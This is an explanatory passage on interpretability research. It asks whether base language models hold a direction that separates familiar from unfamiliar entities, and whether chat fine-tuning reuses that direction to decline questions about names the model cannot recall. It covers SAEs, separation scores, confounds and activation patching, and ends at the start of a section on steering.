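# Entity-familiarity representations in base language models and their reuse for refusal after chat fine-tuning

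## What do base model, chat model and familiarity direction mean?

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studies entity familiarity, meaning whether a language model has an internal signal that separates the names it can recall facts about from the names it cannot, and how that signal affects its answers. One pair of names it uses is LeBron James, the basketball player, and Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. A user can ask the model when each was born. James's birth date (30 December 1984) appears all over the web, but Brown has none, so the right reply about Brown is some version of "I don't know".

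A base model is trained only to continue text, and it typically gives a date for both James and Brown. A chat model is trained further to converse and follow instructions. It typically gives the date for James and may decline to give one for Brown. The chat version of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, declines in the example that Ferrando and colleagues print.

A named person, film, city or song is a "known" entity for a model if the model can produce correct facts about it when tested, and "unknown" otherwise. These labels don't depend on whether the entity is real. Leo Barnhorst was a real basketball player, but he is as unknown to the smallest Gemma 2 model as Wilson Brown. He might be a known entity for a larger model.

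### Pretraining and post-training

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its computation, so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. The result is the base model, which writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating.

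A base model makes up a birthday because of its training objective. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat pretraining as density estimation, meaning that the model learns to approximate the distribution of its training text. In ordinary text, a date usually follows a question about a birth date. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would fit the text very badly, so pretraining discourages that behaviour. For Wilson Brown, the model therefore assigns most of the probability to dates, and since no pattern in the training text favours any one of them, the date it produces is a guess. If the guess is wrong, it is a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement. Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate for arbitrary facts like this. If 20% of the birthdays in the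 training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

That argument is about a base model's outputs, which are poor evidence of what the model represents internally. A base model could print an invented date even if its internal state differs sharply between the invented name and the famous one, because the pretraining objective doesn't require it to express that difference by writing "I don't know".

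Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample conversations, followed by preference training and reinforcement learning, in which developers reinforce the replies that raters or automatic scorers prefer. Chat models also use a template, a fixed set of markers around the user's words and the model's reply, which base models are not trained to use. Some developers deliberately include "I don't know" in the training data. The Gemma 2 technical report, which Ferrando and colleagues cite, mentions reducing hallucination with data that encourages refusals.

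Chat fine-tuning doesn't always teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame how most tests are scored. A correct answer earns a point and an admission of ignorance earns nothing, so tuning a model for test scores trains it to guess.

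### A property as a direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Gemma 2 has 26 layers in its 2-billion-parameter version and 42 in its 9-billion-parameter version. For each token, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) that every layer reads and adds to. This running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each token separately. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Any information about the name "Wilson Brown" that a late layer uses has to pass through it.

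A transformer of this kind computes the vector at "Wilson" without access to the later word "Brown", and many famous people are named Wilson. The vector can first reflect the whole name at its last token, so researchers usually look for familiarity there.

Researchers look for familiarity as a direction. A vector with three numbers is an arrow in ordinary space, and a vector with thousands is an arrow in a space with more dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model encodes properties of its input, such as whether a sentence is cheerful, as particular directions in this space. If $d$ is a direction of length 1, the strength of the property in a vector $x$ is the dot product $x \cdot d$, which is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. For $x = (2, 1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 1, 0)$, the strength is 1. In a real model,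 a direction almost never lines up with a single coordinate, so nobody can find one by reading down the list of numbers.

A familiarity direction is a direction in the residual stream whose strength separates known entities from unknown ones. There is a "known" direction, strong on names like LeBron James, and an "unknown" one, strong on names like Wilson Brown. They are separate because the method Ferrando and colleagues use to find them gives only strengths of zero or more, so a single direction can't be positive for known entities and negative for unknown ones. The two need not point in exactly opposite directions.

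### Sparse autoencoders

That method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that takes a vector from the residual stream and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has two steps. With $x$ as a row vector, the encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is,

$$a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(x\,W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those activations,

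$$\hat{x} = a(x)\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

During training, the SAE learns the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$, the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$, and a separate positive threshold $\theta$ for each entry. JumpReLU leaves an entry unchanged if it exceeds its threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction of the dictionary, and there are far more rows than the vector has numbers. The SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained and released for Gemma 2 have between about 16,000 and about a million rows.

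Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the entries that are active, at a price of $\lambda$ each. Without the second term a dictionary this large could rebuild any vector in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The price on active entries pushes the SAE towards directions that each account for a lot when they occur, and the hope is that these are the directions in which the model itself encodes things.

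In a toy dictionary with the rows $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0.6,0,0.8)$ and offsets of zero, the sparsest exact reconstruction of $x = (2,1,0)$ has activations $(2,1,0,0)$, meaning two parts of the first direction and one part of the second. If the second direction represented "unknown entity", the SAE's activation for unfamiliarity would be 1 for this vector, and it should be zero for a famous name.

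Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary's entries "latents" and reserve the more common word "features" for the concepts that the language model is supposed to represent. This distinction is useful because an SAE learns the latents, and experiments are needed to test whether they match concepts in the model. People give latents names such as "unknown entity" after looking at the text on which they are active, so the names are interpretations.

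Most of the Gemma Scope dictionaries come from base models, and Ferrando and colleagues use those on the chat model as well. They can do this because the chat model has the same layers and the same vector length as its base model. But there is no reason to expect two models of identical shape, each pretrained from its own random starting weights, to use the same direction for the same thing, so a dictionary from one should be close to useless on the other without some translation. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) provides such a translation for models of different sizes, using an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) from one residual stream to the other.

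Chat fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them little compared with pretraining, so later layers still read the directions that earlier layers write. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly re-weights the base model's existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little influence on next-token prediction. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a related account, in which the old features remain and fine-tuning changes when and how strongly they are active. On either view, an SAE dictionary trained on the base model stays usable on the chat model, though it may miss whatever fine-tuning added. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, applied an SAE trained on GPT-4o's base model to post-trained versions. Whether the dictionary still fits has to be tested for each pair of models,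 since fine-tuning that changed the weights enough would make it unusable.

### Steering and orthogonalisation

A direction can separate known from unknown names even if no later layer uses it. To test whether later layers do use it, researchers change the direction's strength and check whether the model's answers change. The two standard ways of doing this alter different things.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. At a chosen layer and at chosen tokens, one replaces the residual stream vector by

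$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. With $x = (2,1,0)$, $d = (0,1,0)$ and $\alpha = 3$ the result is $(2,4,0)$. In the toy dictionary above this is the same as turning the second latent up from 1 to 4 and leaving the rest alone, which is why a latent found with an SAE can serve directly as a steering direction. The value of $\alpha$ means nothing until one compares it with the length of $x$. Here that length is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24, so a push of 3 is larger than the whole vector it acts on, and with pushes of that size in a real model one has to worry about simply breaking it. A common control is to push equally hard along a random direction.

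Orthogonalisation changes the weights. Every component that writes to the residual stream does so through an output matrix $W$, whose rows have the same length as the residual stream vector. For a row vector $d$ of length 1, one replaces each of these matrices by

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d.$$

Each entry of $W d^{\top}$ is the amount of $d$ in one row of $W$, and multiplying by $d$ turns those amounts back into vectors to subtract. If a row is $(2,1,0)$ and $d = (0,1,0)$, the row contains 1 unit of $d$, and subtracting $1 \cdot (0,1,0)$ leaves $(2,0,0)$. The vector $d$ must have unit length because with $d = (0,2,0)$, for example, the same formula would subtract too much and give $(2,-3,0)$, which has a component opposite to $d$.

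The edited matrix therefore cannot write along $d$ for any input. If a component feeds the vector $h$ into this matrix, the amount of $d$ in the result is $h W_{\text{new}} d^{\top} = h W d^{\top} - h W d^{\top}(d d^{\top})$, which is zero because $d d^{\top} = 1$. If every matrix that writes to the residual stream is edited this way, none of them can write along $d$ at any layer or token.

Steering with a negative $\alpha$ shifts the strength of a direction by a fixed amount, while orthogonalisation sets the strength to zero whatever it was. An $\alpha$ of $-1$ turns $(2,1,0)$ into $(2,0,0)$, as orthogonalisation does, but it turns $(2,5,0)$ into $(2,4,0)$, where orthogonalisation gives $(2,0,0)$. Steering can therefore show that more of a direction is enough to change an answer, and orthogonalisation helps test whether the direction is needed at all.

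### Knowledge refusal, safety refusal and the reuse hypothesis

These interventions are meant to change a chat model's refusals, which can happen for more than one reason. Ferrando and colleagues define a knowledge refusal, also called an abstention, as declining to answer for reasons such as missing information or lack of access to a database. A safety refusal is declining a request as harmful or against policy, such as a request for help building a weapon.

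Safety refusals and knowledge refusals can look alike, since either may open with an apology and "I can't", but a safety refusal depends on what the user wants and a knowledge refusal depends on what the model can recall. A model could recall every relevant fact and still refuse for safety, or it could refuse a harmless question about a birthday because it can't recall the answer. A direction that controls one kind of refusal may not affect the other. Some requests, such as one for Wilson Brown's home address, could draw either kind. The definition classifies a refusal by the reason the model states, which may not be the actual cause. For example, one of the stock phrases that Ferrando and colleagues count is that the model has no access to real-time information, which it wouldn't need to give a basketball player's date of birth.

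Base models aren't trained to give either kind of refusal as an assistant would, so a chat model's ability to abstain when asked about unfamiliar names needs an explanation. The reuse hypothesis is that pretraining already produces a signal that separates known from unknown entities, and chat fine-tuning connects this signal to refusal instead of learning a new detector. Ferrando and colleagues propose this hypothesis based on directions they found in base models. Under rival explanations, fine-tuning built or substantially rebuilt the detector.

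Whether the familiarity signal comes from pretraining or fine-tuning matters a good deal for portability, meaning whether a direction, dictionary or method made on one model version works on another. If the signal comes from pretraining, every chat model descended from the same base model inherits it, and a developer who has found the direction once has a fair chance of using it on the next release from that base. If each round of fine-tuning produces its own detector, the developer has to search again for each release. Transfer to a newly pretrained model is difficult in either case, because even if that model develops its own familiarity signal, the signal has no reason to lie along the old direction. A steering recipe may also fail after an update that reuses the signal, since a later round of fine-tuning could leave the signal unchanged but alter how strongly refusal depends on it.

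## Do base models already represent whether they know an entity?

The reuse hypothesis requires a familiarity signal that exists before chat fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched base models, first the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and then Llama 3.1 8B. In each they found some latents that are active mostly on names the model can't recall facts about, and others that are active mostly on names it can. It is harder to tell whether these latents track knowledge or something that usually comes with it, such as how common or ordinary-looking a name is.

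### Sorting names by what the model can recall

To get labelled names for their search, Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts. Each entry has facts to test, including a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, a city's country, population, elevation and coordinates, and a song's artist, album, year and genre. The model completes a sentence about each fact, and a fuzzy string match, which tolerates small differences in wording, compares the completion with the Wikidata entry.

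An entity is known if the model gets at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it gets none right. The researchers discarded everything in between. This makes the labels cleaner, but the scores below only compare the two ends of the range and leave out the doubtful cases that would come up all the time in deployment.

### The separation score

For every name, Ferrando and colleagues took the residual stream vector at the last token, ran it through each layer's SAE and noted which latents were active. Write $f^{\text{unknown}}$ for the share of unknown entities on which a latent is active, and $f^{\text{known}}$ for the share of known ones. The latent's separation score for unknown entities is

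$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}.$$

A latent's score for unknown entities is the fraction of unknown entities on which it is active minus the fraction of known entities on which it is active. The score is 1 if the latent is active on every unknown entity and no known one, and 0 if it is active equally often on both. The score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed.

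A latent could score well on players simply because it is about obscure basketball. To find general latents, the researchers computed the score separately for each entity type $t$ and kept the lowest of the four. Their "unknown entity latent" is the one, among all latents $j$ in all layers $l$, whose lowest score is highest:

$$(l^*, j^*) = \arg\max_{l,j}\; \min_{t}\; s^{\text{unknown},t}_{l,j}.$$

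They chose the known entity latent in the same way. They also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset for pretraining language models, because a latent active that often in ordinary text can't be specific to names.

The following numbers are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose the search had only three latents to choose from, with these separation scores:

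| Invented latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score | Active on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.8% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 12% |

Latent A is active on 90% of the unknown players and 5% of the known ones, so its score on players is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. It has the best average of the three, but its lowest score is only 0.05, on cities. Latent C has the highest minimum score, 0.50, but the filter removes it because it is active on 12% of random tokens. The rule therefore picks B, which isn't the best latent for any single type.

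Taking the lowest score also reduces the risk of selecting a latent that did well by chance. Even the smallest dictionaries contain more than 400,000 latents across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, and some of them will separate one sample of players by chance. A latent is much less likely to separate four different sets of names by chance.

### Where the scores peak

In Gemma 2 2B, the best separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The lowest score across entity types also rises. Early latents tend to separate known from unknown entities for only some types, while more general latents appear in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues also found general latents concentrated in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result is some evidence that the pattern isn't specific to Gemma, since Meta pretrained that model separately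 and its SAEs come from a different suite, Llama Scope.

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, computed the same kind of score for single facts. They labelled a fact "known" if the model gives the right answer a high probability and "forgotten" if it gives it a very low one, so a player can have a known birthplace and a forgotten birth date. For Gemma 2 2B, just over half of the entities in their data (1,865 of 3,669) were neither wholly known nor wholly forgotten. The scores for known facts still peaked in the middle layers, around layers 6 to 14, which is consistent with the layer 9 peak for whole entities. The scores for forgotten facts were lower and more erratic. A model can recognise a name without getting a particular fact about it right, so a familiarity latent can at best indicate that the model has something to recall.

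On hand-picked pairs, the latents that Ferrando and colleagues selected in Gemma 2 2B behave as labeled. The known latent is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown latent is active on the altered versions "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also had a language model write sentences about companies, apps, monuments and made-up things such as "Quixium alloy", and they took the activations on those sentences as a sign that the latents are general. Such examples are useful for forming a hypothesis, but they don't give an error rate.

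### Songs from after the cutoff

A stricter test uses names the model can't have learned about. Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 titles of songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, which they give as August 2024. If the latents track whether the model knows an entity, the unknown latent should be active on most of these titles and the known latent on few.

In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown latent was active on 53% of the titles and the known latent on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% in Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and 13.4% in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, on titles that weren't used to choose the latents. The titles are also real ones by real songwriters, so the latents aren't just detecting made-up names.

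The latents are mediocre detectors, though. In both Gemma models, the unknown latent was inactive on nearly half of the titles. Some of those titles may have been familiar to the models, because new songs can reuse stock phrases or the titles of famous old songs. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the titles may overlap with the pretraining data. The 76% for Llama is also weaker evidence than it appears. Its unknown latent is active on 2.6% of tokens in ordinary web text, about five times as often as the one in Gemma 2 2B, so it would catch more titles even if it were no better at distinguishing unknown titles from known ones.

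### The token-likelihood objection

The last token of a name is usually easy to predict if the name is famous but not if it is obscure. After reading "LeBron", for example, a model gives "James" a high probability, but "Wilson" doesn't make "Brown" especially likely. The latents might therefore encode only how predictable the current token was, with no connection to recall. Ferrando and colleagues call this the token likelihood hypothesis. It predicts that the known latent is more active on predictable tokens and the unknown latent on surprising ones.

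They tested it on FineWeb, a large corpus of web text. At each token, they recorded the latent's activation and the probability the model had given that token beforehand, then correlated the two. The last column below is converted from their figures, as explained underneath.

| Model | Latent | Share of tokens where active | Correlation with token probability | Approximate gap in standard deviations |
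|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | known | 0.6% | 0.067 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 2B | unknown | 0.5% | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | known | 0.9% | 0.062 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | unknown | 0.9% | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | known | 0.2% | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | unknown | 2.6% | 0.047 | 0.30 |

Ferrando and colleagues call these correlations negligible. They are certainly small, but a latent that is active this rarely will show a small correlation even if it is strongly related to predictability. For a latent that is simply on or off, and on for a share $p$ of tokens, the correlation is

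$$r = \Delta\,\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in average token probability between the tokens where the latent is on and all the others, in standard deviations. With $p = 0.006$ the square root is about 0.077, so a correlation of 0.067 corresponds to a gap of about 0.87. The conversion is rough, because the published correlations use the activation values and not just on and off.

A gap of 0.87 standard deviations is large. In the two Gemma models, the tokens on which the known latent is active seem to be a good deal more predictable than average. This doesn't prove the objection right, since "James" is predictable after "LeBron" whatever the latent encodes. It does mean that the small correlations can't rule the objection out for the known latents in Gemma. They do better for the unknown latents, where the hypothesis predicts a negative correlation and the measured ones are zero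 or slightly positive. (Ferrando and colleagues also mention a modest tendency for tokens with an active unknown latent to have lower probabilities than the baseline.)

Ordinary text is full of predictable tokens, mostly grammatical words and the ends of common phrases, but the known latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of all tokens. This suggests that the latent doesn't just track predictability, and it seems to me a simpler and stronger argument than the correlations.

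The latent can't be a general measure of predictability, but it could still mark predictable endings of names in particular. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare known and unknown names whose last tokens the model predicts equally well.

### Name frequency

Frequency is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a model learns about an entity largely through repeated mentions in its training text. A latent that measured only how often a name occurred there would still get a high separation score.

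*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) offers some evidence that models represent more than an entity's popularity. It uses a probe, a small classifier or regression fit to a model's internal vectors to test what information they hold. The model reads "This document describes" followed by a name. The probe takes the vector at the name's last token, averaged over three layers about three quarters of the way up, and predicts what share of questions about that entity the model will answer correctly. The data cover 3,472 entities with about five questions each, and the probe is tested on entities it was not trained on.

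Across six models, the probe's predictions correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. Wikipedia page views correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, and their logarithm also correlated less strongly than the probe's predictions. So the vector at a name holds information that page views lack about what the model can recall. However, page views only approximate how often a name appears in the training text, and a direct count might predict accuracy better.

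Familiarity also follows popularity more closely in some models than in others. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) assembled 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities in ten bands of Wikipedia page views, plus 240 invented ones, and fitted probes to twelve chat models. Among the real entities, the familiarity score rose with page views in Bielik and PLLuM, two model families adapted to Polish, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. Those models may have been trained on so little text about most of these people that a popular Polish writer is almost as unfamiliar as an obscure one, so the low correlation does not prove that familiarity is independent of frequency in them.

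Testing the known latent on names that occur often but with few facts attached would show whether it tracks frequency or knowledge. A press photographer's name, for instance, might appear under thousands of pictures and nowhere else. If the latent were active on names like this, it would be tracking frequency. The four entity types that Ferrando and colleagues used don't isolate such names.

### Odd spelling

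A latent that detects odd letter sequences rather than unfamiliar entities would also be active on a misspelled name like "Michael Joordan". The separation scores use real names from Wikidata, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because obscure names may contain rarer letter sequences than famous ones.

Brzezinka measured how well spelling alone separates real names from invented ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real name gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The invented names had about as many tokens as the real ones, and length alone barely separated them. A classifier that saw only short letter sequences reached 0.786, while probes on the internal vectors of the largest model in each family reached 0.859 to 0.934. Those models therefore hold information beyond spelling, though spelling could account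 for a good part of the separation.

An earlier study of four Bielik chat models, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), avoided the problem of made-up spellings by using only real names. It compared famous names with obscure ones, 42 of each for every entity type. A measure of how concentrated the activity is across a layer's neurons separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. However, famous and obscure names differ in frequency by design, so frequency is again a confound.

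Gottesman and Geva have the best evidence that the probe's scores don't depend only on spelling. They trained LLaMA2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities. The probe's scores for those entities rose, while its scores for other entities tended to fall. Spelling can't explain these changes, because the names were spelled the same before and after training. Frequency still could, since the extra articles also exposed the model to the names more often.

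### Label noise

The labels contain mistakes, as Ferrando and colleagues say themselves. A model may guess two facts about a song it has never encountered, or know a film well and still miss the particular facts in the test. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the latent, they make it look worse than it is. Suppose that a share $e_1$ of the entities labelled "unknown" are really known, and a share $e_2$ of those labelled "known" are really unknown. Then

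$$s_{\text{measured}} = (1 - e_1 - e_2)\, s_{\text{true}}.$$

With 10% mistakes in each direction, a perfect latent would score 0.8.

Labeling mistakes that depend on the name itself are more troublesome. A model that has never read about a small town with a Polish-looking name can still guess that it is in Poland, and one more lucky answer is enough for the town to count as known. The labels then partly reflect how much a name reveals about the entity, and a latent that tracks this could be mistaken for one that tracks knowledge. Tamoyan and colleagues had a related problem with their sentence templates, some of which were phrased in ways that created spurious correlations, and they dropped problematic attributes such as city coordinates.

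### Evidence that the signal comes from pretraining

None of these confounds affects the question of timing. Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in models that had not yet gone through post-training. The signal also doesn't seem to depend on conversations with chat assistants, including refusals, which may be common in recent pretraining text. Gottesman and Geva's probe worked on GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and on Pythia, a family of research models whose training text dates from 2020. Both were trained on text that predates the chat assistants in wide use today. The probe also did about as well on Vicuna 13B, the one chat model in the set, as on the base model LLaMA2 13B (0.60 against 0.58), so it gained little from chat training.

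Tamoyan and colleagues followed the fact-level signal through Pythia's pretraining and report that it appears very early. Their probes' performance also depended on model size. AUROC rose from 0.55, close to chance, at 70 million parameters to 0.84 at 1.4 billion, then barely improved at 6.9 and 12 billion.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, started with six chat models. For each model, they sampled ten answers to each of a large set of trivia questions, kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, and fitted a classifier to the activity of neurons in the feed-forward layers. Fewer than 0.1% of the neurons were enough to predict hallucinated answers. The researchers then applied each classifier to the corresponding base model without refitting it. The classifiers predicted hallucinations in all six base models, with an AUROC above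 0.86 for the Mistral models on the trivia questions.

Gao and colleagues also ranked all neurons by how much fine-tuning had changed their weights, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. In Mistral Small, the hallucination neurons averaged about 0.97, so they were among the neurons that changed least. For the Gemma and Llama models, the researchers report only that the averages were above 0.58. A typical neuron would be at 0.5, so the hallucination neurons in those models may have been only slightly more stable than most.

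These neurons are not a familiarity signal, however. Gao and colleagues measured them while the model was writing its answer, and amplifying them made models more compliant in general, even with false premises and harmful instructions. On questions about invented things, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for a classifier built on random neurons. The study supports the view that fine-tuning can leave a hallucination-related signal from pretraining largely intact. This makes it more plausible that a familiarity signal also survives fine-tuning, but the study didn't test that.

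*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, a paper from 2026, concerns neurons for individual entities in Qwen models from Alibaba.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* finds that in the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, an entity's acronym and full name share the same top-ranked neuron, as does "Paris" written in several scripts. This suggests that fine-tuning preserved the mapping from names to neurons. In the base model of Qwen3-8B, these neurons are also concentrated in early layers, but suppressing them has a less clean effect. A neuron for Paris doesn't detect familiarity in general, though a general familiarity signal in later layers could draw on many such neurons.

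For newer model families, the most direct evidence of where familiarity representations originate is Brzezinka's comparison of two base models with their Polish descendants. The average rank correlation between familiarity and page views was 0.102 in the base model Mistral NeMo 12B and 0.277 in PLLuM 12B, which its developers made by further pretraining Mistral NeMo on Polish text. For Llama 3.1 8B and its PLLuM descendant, the correlations were 0.193 and 0.359. Brzezinka attributes the increase to the further pretraining alone, but the PLLuM versions had also been instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Instruction tuning by itself seems an unlikely cause, because the correlation stayed low in the chat versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.

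Refusal training seems an even less likely source of these familiarity representations. Brzezinka's probes separated real from invented names in the largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models, even though each model gave 1,600 answers, a quarter of them about invented entities, without a single refusal.

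## What does the familiarity signal do before a model is taught to refuse?

Base models have a familiarity signal even though nobody has trained them to say "I don't know". Pretraining only rewards better next-token predictions, so the signal presumably either improves those predictions or is a side effect of something that does. Tamoyan and colleagues use probes to detect whether a model is about to recall a fact correctly, and they say it isn't known how next-token training produces the signal their probes pick up. Researchers have tested some of the plausible explanations much more than others.

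### Why next-word prediction might produce the signal

The signal might control the retrieval of stored facts. A model has facts about LeBron James stored in its weights and nothing about Wilson Brown. If later layers looked up Brown's team anyway, they might retrieve the team of some other Brown. A familiarity signal could make those layers rely less on the name and more on the rest of the sentence. This explanation has the most direct tests, and the results are mixed.

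The signal might also help the model adjust its confidence. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces, each a single token. For an unknown person, the best prediction gives each place 1%, for a loss of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. If the model instead puts 90% on one place at random and splits the rest evenly, its average loss rises to about 6.8. For a known person, putting 90% on the correct place gives a loss of about 0.1. The model therefore gets the lowest loss by concentrating probability on one answer for known people and spreading it out for unknown ones, which requires some way to distinguish them.

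How familiar a name is also affects what text is likely to follow it. A journalist will usually explain who Wilson Brown is, but not who LeBron James is. A model that represents familiarity could use it to predict whether an explanation comes next. This is still a conjecture, because the steering experiments on familiarity directions measured attention and answers to questions, not what a base model writes after a name.

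Frequency could also help a model guess. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes controlled training runs in which models go through a phase of comparing entities by their frequency. A model in this phase might guess that the country that appears more often in its training data has the larger area. Representing frequency would then be useful before the model has learned any areas. If familiarity directions developed from this heuristic, we should expect them to track frequency at least as closely as they track recall.

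Finally, the signal could be a by-product of storing facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) found that the quality of a model's linear representations of facts is closely related to how often the relevant terms occur together in the training text. A regression on these measurements could estimate how often a model had seen a term, even for a model with different pretraining data. Storing facts therefore leaves information about term frequency in the model, whether or not any later layer uses it.

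### How a fact gets from the name to the answer

To test the retrieval explanation, one has to know how a model recalls a fact. Consider the prompt "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". The standard account has three stages:

1. Attention heads in early layers gather the parts of the name at its last token, "Men". (A head is one of several units that work in parallel in a layer's attention part.) The vector there now represents the film and not just the word.
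2. The following layers, especially their feed-forward parts, add stored attributes of the film to the vector at "Men", such as its director and genre.
3. Attention heads in later layers copy the relevant attribute from "Men" to the final token, "by", where the model predicts the next word.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports redundancy in the layers that process the entity's tokens, so recall can survive the loss of some of them. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that, at the final token, information about the relation ("directed by") starts to control the output 10 to 16 tested layers before information about the entity does, a gap of 31–44% of the network's depth. Information about the entity is available at its own token from the earliest layers, but it doesn't affect the answer until later heads move it. A familiarity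 signal at the name could influence this transfer.

It could do so through the attention weights. At the final token, a head computes a query vector $q$. It also computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from the residual stream at each token $j$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight on token $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j)}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i)},$$

and the head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If we ignore normalisation, the key is $k_j = x_j W_K$ for some learned matrix $W_K$. Adding $\alpha d$ to the residual stream at the name then changes $q \cdot k_j$ by $\alpha\, q \cdot (d W_K)$. If this is positive for the known direction, the head takes more from familiar names. For example, if a head divides its attention equally between two tokens, raising the name's score by 1 increases its weight from 50% to 73%, and lowering it by 1 reduces the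 weight to 27%.

### Activation patching

Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching to find the heads that do the copying in Gemma 2. In this method, researchers run the model on a prompt about a known entity and save one of its internal vectors. They then run it on a matching prompt about an unknown entity, replacing the vector in the same place with the saved one. If the answer moves towards the known entity's answer, the saved vector carried information that affects the answer.

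They measured the change with logits, the scores that a model computes for each possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. In their illustration, the answer for the known player is "Lakers" and the answer for the unknown one is "Warriors". The measure is

$$R = \frac{(\text{logit}_{\text{Lakers}} - \text{logit}_{\text{Warriors}})_{\text{patched}}}{(\text{logit}_{\text{Lakers}} - \text{logit}_{\text{Warriors}})_{\text{known prompt}}}.$$

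A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the preference for "Lakers". For example, if the difference is 4 on the known prompt and −2 on the unknown one, a patch that raises the unknown prompt's difference to 3 scores 3/4 = 0.75. Without a patch, the score in this example would be −0.5, so even a score of 0 means that the patch had some effect.

The results matched the standard account for all four entity types in both Gemma sizes. In Gemma 2 2B, two heads that mattered across entity types were L18H5 (layer 18, head 5) and L20H3 (layer 20, head 3). These heads mostly promote tokens that are attributes of the entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both promote "Reggae" and "Jamaican". Some of the promoted tokens are wrong. For the German town of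 Detmold, L18H5 promotes "Westfalen", its region, but also "Lancaster".

Patching can't isolate the role of familiarity in this process, because a vector from a LeBron James prompt contains his attributes as well as any sign that he is familiar. Separating the two requires changing only the familiarity direction.

### Steering and attention to the name

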